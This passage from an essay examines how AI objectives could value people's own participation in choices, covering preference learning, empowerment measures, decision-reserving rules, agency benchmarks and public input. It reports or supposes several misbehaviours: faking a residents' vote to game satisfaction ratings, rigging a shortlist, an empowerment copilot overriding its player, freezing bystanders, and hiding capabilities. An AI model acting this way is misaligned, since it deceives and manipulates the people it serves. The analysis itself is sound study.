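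Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention keeping a promise as something that Markov rewards can't easily express, since whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. A fair trial is similar, because the judge must hear the defendant before giving a verdict. A utility function over whole histories can represent both, but it can also fit any behaviour, just as outcomes can if they are redescribed without limit. A program could "explain" Leila's month by assuming she wanted to cook on exactly the evenings when she cooked, but this would predict nothing about next month.

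Even a full history leaves out what people could have done. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exactly when Markovian rewards can express three further classes of task, including "modal" ones, where what is possible matters as well as what happens. An unused right seems to matter in this way. If Frey and Stutzer are correct that Swiss citizens benefit from being able to demand a referendum, people could be better off in a canton with that right than in one without it, even if the two cantons had identical histories with no referendums.

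### Are preferences the wrong thing to learn?

Leila's neighbour Tom also cooks instead of ordering in, but he does it to avoid the packaging. A list of preferences has the same entry for both of them. When the delivery firm switches to reusable boxes, only Tom should accept the offer, but an assistant couldn't work that out from the list.

This applies a more general argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They point out that a preference only ranks two options and doesn't show why someone prefers one of them. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so an assistant that doesn't know these has little basis for predicting how someone will feel about a new option. They add that people sometimes have no preference because the options are good in such different ways that they are neither better, worse nor equally good. A single score for each option can't represent this.

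They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as whether a dinner is tasty, quick or homemade. She then weighs these standards against each other as far as she can, and finally chooses. They also argue that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake would help negotiate, rather than the user's preferences. Such an assistant would not presume to know what a user values, and it would respect her autonomy when a choice is hard.

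*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. It also warns that as researchers replace human annotators with synthetic data and language-model judges, people may lose ways to contest the values these systems learn.

A defender of preferences could reply that Leila's case needs only a better description of the options. She prefers cooking a meal of quality 6 to receiving one of quality 8, and the first program failed because it ignored the cooking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a version of this reply, which treats values such as helpfulness as features that a reward function can score. They object that it assumes people can always trade one value against another. They also think that many values are too complex to treat as simple features, since judging whether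 an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do.

The defender seems to be right about cooking, because it is easy to observe who made the dinner. The objection is stronger for a respectful hearing. A judge can say the same words sincerely or as a formality, and a program would need to understand how the defendant interprets them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. That may concede too much, because somebody who enjoys choosing vegetables at the market would lose that enjoyment if a program did the shopping, even if it shopped well. A score based on quality and cost would not include this loss. Using such a score for a narrow task is safe only if the designers also know that the user doesn't care about doing the task herself.

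Another reply is that standards for assistants have the same difficulties as preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) agrees that data on preferences are unreliable when people have no preference, but adds that the standards for a role can also leave two options incomparable. A good assistant should save people effort and also let them do what they value. When Leila comes home exhausted and starts chopping onions, these standards may not settle whether the assistant should offer to take over. According to the paper, developers will probably keep using preferences anyway because behavioural data are plentiful. Letting people answer "neither is better" may not help much, since they would have to distinguish that judgement from being unsure or indifferent.

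*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, also rejects preferences as the target, but for different reasons. It argues that clear and legitimate preferences often add up to harmful results for society, and that a negotiation between people with unacceptable values could endorse those values. The same concern applies to preferences about process. Some people enjoy having power over others, and an assistant that learned this accurately would still have no good reason to help them gain that power.

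The reply by description also doesn't address changes in what people want. Suppose an assistant makes ordering in a little easier each week, until Leila gets out of practice and no longer feels like cooking. The assistant now satisfies her preferences perfectly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with AI helps to form people's preferences, so satisfying them can't show whether a system respects people's agency or has shaped what they want. Recording who cooked would not solve this, because the designers would also need to decide which changes in a person's tastes are acceptable.

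### Asking for reasons

If preferences are ambiguous because they leave out reasons, a program could collect the reasons as well. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with simulated robot arms. In one set of tasks, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, so a program could predict every comparison correctly from colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours.

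The method attaches a short reason to a comparison, in this case that the cube is larger. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of features that the program uses to describe behaviour. Training then pushes the program to explain the comparison by differences in that direction rather than by any other differences.

In the task of picking up a cube, a program trained on two tasks without reasons ranked 60% of pairs correctly after the colours changed, while the better version of the new method ranked 82% correctly. When the program worked from camera images, the figures were 17% and 71%. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was still 78%. In one of the four tasks, though, a simpler way of using reasons did slightly better.

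Leila's choices have the same structure as the cubes, though the researchers don't make this connection. Every time she cooks, she gets her own recipe, avoids the delivery firm and spends half an hour at the stove, so a program can't tell from her choices which of these she wants. It could tell if she added a short explanation, such as "because I like cooking".

But the reasons in the experiment were synthetic and always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be unreliable or expensive to collect. People may also honestly give reasons that leave out the process, as Hume's merchant would if he said he works for the money. An assistant that believed him might find him a way to earn the same money without working, and leave him as restless as the landowner. Stated reasons are probably best treated as hypotheses that the assistant can check against choices like those in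 the table.

### Learning how people want AI to work

Other recent studies are about how the AI itself does its job, which is a different sense of process. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) uses "process alignment" to mean that a user can control how an AI system produces a result. Someone may care about this control without wanting to do any of the work. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a robot on comparisons labelled with reasons such as safety, smoothness and predictability, and reports a better balance between efficiency and what people prefer. People may like a smooth robot for its own sake, or only because they think it is less likely to hit them.

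*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents adapt to users who differ in how they like to work, such as how often they want the agent to ask for confirmation. The test covers 31 such preferences, which simulated users show through their behaviour without stating them. On average, agents that took these preferences into account matched them 18.5% better and scored 7.6% higher on user experience. Language models played the users and gave the ratings, which agreed only moderately to fairly well with human ratings (correlations of 0.52 to 0.78).

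This is close to a test of procedural utility, because two agents can complete the same task and leave the user with a different experience. Li and colleagues make this point, though they describe it as user experience. But the test's users are simulated, so they can't be better or worse off. A real user might want frequent confirmations because she values control or only because she wants to catch mistakes, and the test doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

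*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) is closer to Leila's case. It tests whether an agent with a memory can learn a user's preferences over several sessions of solving problems together. One of these preferences is for going through a solution in small steps instead of receiving it all at once. A user with this preference may want to take part in the work. But *MultiSessionCollab* justifies such preferences mainly by their effects, such as better learning and more efficient communication, so it does not show that anyone values taking part for its own sake.

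Real conversations are a much larger source of evidence. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained models on users' conversations with chatbots. One of their methods uses a person's follow-up message to rewrite an answer she didn't like, and another scores answers using her long-term history. Both beat strong alternatives at personalisation and following instructions. A long history could in principle reveal that somebody asks for hints when writing stories and for finished text when writing to the tax office. The reported gains don't show whether the models learned such patterns.

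*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes the data for such training as a series of triples, each containing the conversation so far, the model's response and the user's next message. A user who writes "let me try it first" leaves useful evidence. But a user who closes the window and writes the letter herself leaves no next message, and neither does one who is happy with the model's letter and sends it straight away.

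## How could an AI system's objective give weight to process?

An assistant that knows exactly how much Leila enjoys cooking might still order her dinner unless its objective gives it a reason not to. Designers could supply that reason in three ways. They could give the assistant a welfare objective, meaning a goal that refers to people's well-being, and count procedural utility as part of that well-being. They could forbid it to make certain decisions for people, even when it would decide much better. Or they could have it preserve people's empowerment, which is researchers' term for the ability to bring about many different results.

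### Three designs and three recommendations

Marta has to move house within a week, and her assistant has found eight flats she could rent. It can sign the lease on the best one for her, show her two and let her choose, or show her all eight.

The best flat is worth 10 units to her. The shortlist would contain that flat and another worth 6, and she would be equally likely to pick either, so she would get 8 on average. After eight viewings she would be so tired that she would choose roughly at random and get 5 on average. She would also get 1 unit of procedural utility from choosing between two flats and 2 from choosing among eight.

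| What the assistant does | Outcome utility | Procedural utility | Total | Flats she can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the lease itself | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Shows her two flats | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Shows her all eight | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

If the assistant maximises the total, it signs the lease. If a rule reserves the choice of a home to Marta, the assistant can't sign, so it shows her two flats, which is the remaining option with the highest total. If the assistant instead maximises the number of flats she can choose from, it shows her all eight.

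An AI following the welfare objective would still make the decision for her, even though the objective includes process. It would leave her the choice only if she got more than 2 units from choosing between two flats. This could happen less often as AI improves, because the gap between the machine's choice and hers grows, while her enjoyment of choosing may stay the same.

### A feeling of influence

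A welfare objective also needs a measure of procedural utility, and reported satisfaction is the easiest to collect. Suppose an AI system manages a block of flats and lets the residents vote on repairs. The vote raises their average satisfaction from 7 to 7.4, but they sometimes choose a worse project, which later lowers the average to 7.3. If the system instead ignored the ballots and announced its own choice as the winner, the average would stay at 7.4. A system rewarded for reported satisfaction would therefore learn to treat everyone as the clerk treated Omar, and it would score higher the less likely it was to be caught.

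Designers could instead reward the system for giving residents' votes actual influence over the result. An auditor could test this by giving a copy of the system altered ballots and checking whether the result changes. But the system could then earn points by holding votes on matters the residents don't care about, so it would still need evidence of what they value.

People's sense of control may already be a poor guide to how much control they have. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), from Google and its unit Jigsaw, reports on 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who use chatbots daily. They consistently linked their continued use to feeling more capable of acting, but the paper warns that this feeling may not bring material benefits or lasting abilities.

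### Reserving decisions to people

A rule that reserves a decision for Marta doesn't depend on how satisfied she says she is, but it lowers her outcome utility by 2 units on average. The loss could be much larger. If she has bad knees and loves a fourth-floor flat with no lift, the assistant can warn her but has to let her take it.

Designers could allow the assistant to overrule her when it expects her to lose more than, say, 5 units. This would turn the rule back into a process term, since it would treat her right to decide as worth 5 units. It would also let the assistant overrule her more often the more it overestimated her mistakes.

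A strict rule also doesn't suit people who would rather not choose, so the rule could let Marta hand the decision to the assistant and take it back whenever she likes.

A harder problem is that the assistant draws up the shortlist. It could pair the best flat with a damp basement that nobody would take. Marta would then choose the best flat herself, for a total of 11, more than any option in the table. The assistant would have obeyed the rule while making the decision for her. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that when an AI acts for its users, a user who has the final say on whether to use its output doesn't necessarily control the action it carries out. A rule that protects Marta's choice therefore has to cover how the assistant selects her options, for example by letting her see the flats it left out.

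### Measuring what a person can bring about

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can affect its surroundings. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of someone in state *s* as

*E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), where I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)*

*A* is the sequence of actions the person takes over *T* steps, and *S_T* is the resulting state. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information, *I*, measures how much learning the person's actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about that state. The maximum is taken over all the ways the person could choose her actions, so it doesn't depend on what she actually does.

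If someone can reliably bring about any one of *k* results, her empowerment is log₂ *k* bits. Marta has 0 bits if the assistant signs the lease for her, 1 bit if she can choose between two flats, and 3 bits if she can choose among all eight. A button connected to nothing gives 0 bits, however satisfying it is to press, so the fake vote on repairs would add nothing to her empowerment. The measure also includes options that people never use, which fits Frey and Stutzer's idea that having a political right matters more than using it.

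However, it gives very little weight to taking part in a large vote. Nina's single ballot gave her almost no more empowerment over the tram line than Omar had. An assistant that maximised each person's empowerment separately would have hardly any reason to protect an election.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Researchers became interested in empowerment because an assistant can increase it without knowing what a person wants. Du and colleagues first tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trap a person and an assistant can move the blocks. They compared increasing empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses from the person's movements where she wants to go.

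With four blocks around the person and only two possible goals, the assistant that inferred goals always succeeded. When its list of possible goals left out her real one, it succeeded in only 55% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the square she wanted. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time, but she took nearly twice as many steps to reach her goal as she did with an assistant that had a short list including that goal.

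Du and colleagues then had 20 people play a difficult video game in which they land a spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot that can't see the landing site. Training the copilot to increase a rough measure of empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final positions could vary, raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary copilot, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. Some said the copilot kept the craft stable but gave them less control over its sideways movement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the copilot made players feel more in control.

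When empowerment had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because landing would have ended its option to land elsewhere. Empowerment doesn't account for the fact that people usually want options so that they can eventually choose one.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to more complex settings, including a cooperative cooking game. It replaces the maximum in the definition with what the person actually does, which is easier to estimate and leads the assistant to focus on results the person may want. But under this definition, someone who always does the same thing in the same situation scores zero, because an observer learns nothing new from her action. If Marta always picks the sunniest flat, she has no "effective empowerment" over where she lives, even though she gets what she wants.

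### Stopping at the decision

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start a long block of code well, then make a wrong assumption. The researchers trained an assistant on existing programs, using a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was. The assistant learned to complete the predictable part and stop where the programmer had a real choice.

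They compared it with an untrained assistant that was limited to short suggestions, in a study with 18 programmers who didn't know which was which. The programmers preferred the new assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

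This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI to leave decisions to people. But the programmers may have liked getting fewer wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show that they valued deciding. The tasks were also all puzzles of the kind used in programming competitions.

The method assumes that people lose nothing when a machine takes over the predictable parts of an activity. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending it to assistants that automatically take actions the user would predictably have taken. In Leila's kitchen, such an assistant would ask which dish she wanted and then chop the onions, stir the sauce and drain the pasta, since those steps are predictable from the recipe. She would still make every decision but would no longer do most of the cooking. Empowerment protects people's choices, but Hume's hunter and many cooks also enjoy the activity that follows the choice.

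### Options nobody wants

Empowerment counts every result a person can bring about, whether or not anyone would want it. Suppose an assistant can give Marta either a working thermostat with four settings or a panel that changes an indicator light to any of 1,024 colours. The thermostat gives her 2 bits of empowerment and the panel gives her 10, so an assistant maximising empowerment chooses the panel, and Marta stays cold. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that such an assistant can prefer this kind of irrelevant influence to a device that would let the person achieve every goal she might have.

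They also show that measuring how clearly people's goals affect events isn't enough. If someone rewired the thermostat so that each setting produced a different wrong temperature, Marta would never get the temperature she wanted, but an observer could still work out what it was from how hot the room was.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure power by the goals a person could achieve. For each possible goal *g*, they estimate *C(g)*, the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, reduced for delay. Her power is

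*I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ*

They argue for setting *ζ* to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of two goals they choose then has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four goals they choose has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

They then combine people's power in a way that favours the weak:

*P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)*

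With *ξ* = 1, the total is 1 when two people have 2 bits of power each, but about 0.68 when one has 3 bits and the other has 1. An assistant with this objective would therefore have a reason to transfer some power from the stronger person to the weaker.

This measure no longer rewards a rewired thermostat, but it deliberately gives every possible goal equal weight, including goals that nobody has. Restricting the list to goals people are likely to have would solve the problem of the coloured light, but the designers would then need to know what people want, and the method was meant to avoid that requirement. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham cautiously conclude that increasing human power may be a safer goal for AI than maximising utility directly. That seems plausible for an AI system that might badly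 misjudge what people want. It is less convincing for everyday help, where asking Marta whether she is cold would do more good than counting her options.

Like a reward function, the measure could include process if the state of the world included what happened earlier. "Dinner that Leila cooked" could then be a separate goal from "dinner", and an assistant that always cooked would reduce her power to achieve the first goal.

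### Power taken from other people

Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to simulations like those with the blocks. They generated 400 layouts and compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts.

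Assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for a few steps harmed the bystander most often. They repeatedly froze it when it moved near the user. With the same abilities, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment harmed the bystander least often (27%). The researchers suggest that these assistants already allowed for the bystander's movement, so freezing it offered less benefit.

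In a further test, an assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. Among the layouts where the user's assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The simulated worlds were very simple, so the percentages don't measure how often a real assistant would harm anyone. The results do show that a designer who gives weight to one person's control also has to decide how much weight to give everyone else's.

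### How chatbots treat people's decisions

Developers haven't generally trained chatbots to maximise empowerment, but researchers have tested how well chatbots support people's ability to direct their own lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) examined six kinds of behaviour in 25 models, with 500 test messages for each kind. One language model wrote the messages, and another scored the replies by deducting points for specific faults. The table shows average scores out of 100.

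| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoids manipulating the user's values | 42.1 |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6 |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2 |
| Encourages learning | 33.5 |
| Maintains social boundaries | 33.0 |
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2 |

The tests on important decisions and learning are the most relevant to procedural utility. In the first, a user asks the model to make a major life decision for them, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for not deciding themselves, such as stress. The typical model hesitated but then recommended what to do. Average scores varied widely by developer, from 59.5 for Anthropic's models to 17.8 for xAI's. In the learning test, students asked for guidance without the answer, but the typical model explained the steps and then gave the answer.

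The two tests deserve different weight as evidence about process. A student who asks to work something out herself and is told the solution has lost a process she wanted. But a user who begs the model to decide may be one of the people who would pay to avoid choosing, and a model that decides for her loses points. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

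They also compared the automatic scores with the judgements of 468 people. The scoring model agreed moderately with the average human rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), while people agreed less with one another (0.32). People evidently have different ideas of what it means to support someone's agency.

These were models from 2025 and earlier, but later ones seem to have similar weaknesses. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports relatively low scores on user agency and thinking, especially because models intruded on users' planning. It observes that an assistant can complete a task while replacing the user's reasoning, which the conversation was supposed to preserve. The benchmark did not test the learning modes that some companies offer.

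### Disempowerment in real conversations

Tests with invented messages can't show how often such problems arise in practice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

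Severe cases of each kind were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. In the most relevant pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to a partner or relative and sent the chatbot's words almost unchanged. Some regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since few people would return to tell the chatbot.

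Disempowerment, defined this way, is narrower than a loss of procedural utility. Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on her values. For example, they don't count someone as disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. But if she had loved navigating by the stars, she would have lost procedural utility.

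They also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, but the share was far below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. This may be because people like being told what to do until they see the consequences.

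This illustrates the difficulty with rewarding satisfaction, because an assistant trained on immediate ratings could learn to take over decisions that people later wish they had made themselves. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, selecting the replies the model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could instead reflect a lasting wish to defer, in which case some of these users lost nothing they valued.

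### What would be left to do?

If machines eventually do everything better than people, every activity will become like Leila's cooking, and people will do things themselves only because they want to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed this in "Fun Theory", a series of essays from 2008 and 2009. In "High Challenge", he argues that people can value the whole course of an activity, including the work, not only its end. A future that gave people every result they wanted could therefore still be bad if it left them nothing difficult to do.

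"Free to Optimize" considers how a very powerful AI could help people without running their lives. It favors having the AI improve the background conditions once and then let people's own choices determine what happens to them, instead of correcting each mistake. For Marta, this might mean making sure that no flat on the market is damp or dangerous and then leaving her to choose. Leaving the decision to her would then risk much less harm, because her worst mistake would no longer be very bad.

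Another essay, "Harmful Options", argues that an extra option can make people worse off even if nobody has to take it. Someone who is enjoying a hard puzzle may enjoy it less if the solution is always one tap away, because she has to keep deciding not to look. This counts against empowerment as an objective, since empowerment can never fall when someone adds an option and leaves the rest unchanged. It also means that an AI could spoil an activity just by offering to take over.

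In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a world in which people no longer need jobs from one in which much of their leisure has lost its point too. In the second world, nobody needs to exercise for their health if a pill keeps everyone fit, and a person has no practical reason to go shopping if software knows her taste better than she does.

Bostrom thinks that much would remain, including pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as they do in games. A golfer who had a robot drop the ball in the hole wouldn't have played golf, so a better machine doesn't make his effort pointless. Some purposes would also come from other people, since a child may want her father to read the story even if a machine reads it better.

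If Hume was right that people enjoy a pursuit only when they care about its end, such purposes may not be enough, because it may be hard to care about growing food that nobody needs. People kept playing chess after computers became unbeatable, which is reassuring, but most players also have work, families and problems that matter outside the game, so their example doesn't show whether a whole life of games would be satisfying.

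An AI system could keep people's work important by leaving real problems for them to solve. But if the problem is a deadly disease, scientists' enjoyment of the search could hardly justify the deaths that occur while they look for a cure the system could already produce. The system could hide this ability, but then the scientists would be wrong to believe that patients depended on them. Leaving problems to people is much easier to defend when they know the system could solve them and nobody else suffers from the delay.

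### Letting the public set the objective

Whether an AI system's objective gives weight to process is a separate question from whether the public had a say in choosing that objective. An objective can give weight to process without any public input, and the public could choose an objective based only on results. Companies have begun to experiment with public input.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one such experiment with about 1,000 Americans, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). It built on a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called its "constitution". According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public suggested and voted on guidelines for how AI should behave. The researchers selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained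 a model on them. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an OpenAI survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, whose views largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says that such projects help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

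The published results of these projects cover the public's views, the rules and the models. Neither company appears to have measured whether taking part made people feel more satisfied, respected or in control, so the projects provide no direct evidence of procedural utility. Any benefit was probably small, because the companies decided how to use participants' answers, and hundreds of millions of users were never asked. A few users might still feel better knowing that the company had consulted people like them.

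Public input can also leave some people with an objective they dislike. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. If most people voted for assistants that make decisions for them, those who enjoy deciding would be outvoted. Personal matters such as cooking or choosing a flat don't need a single answer, so each user could tell her assistant which decisions to leave to her. A vote is more useful for rules that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether an assistant may reduce a bystander's options to help its user.
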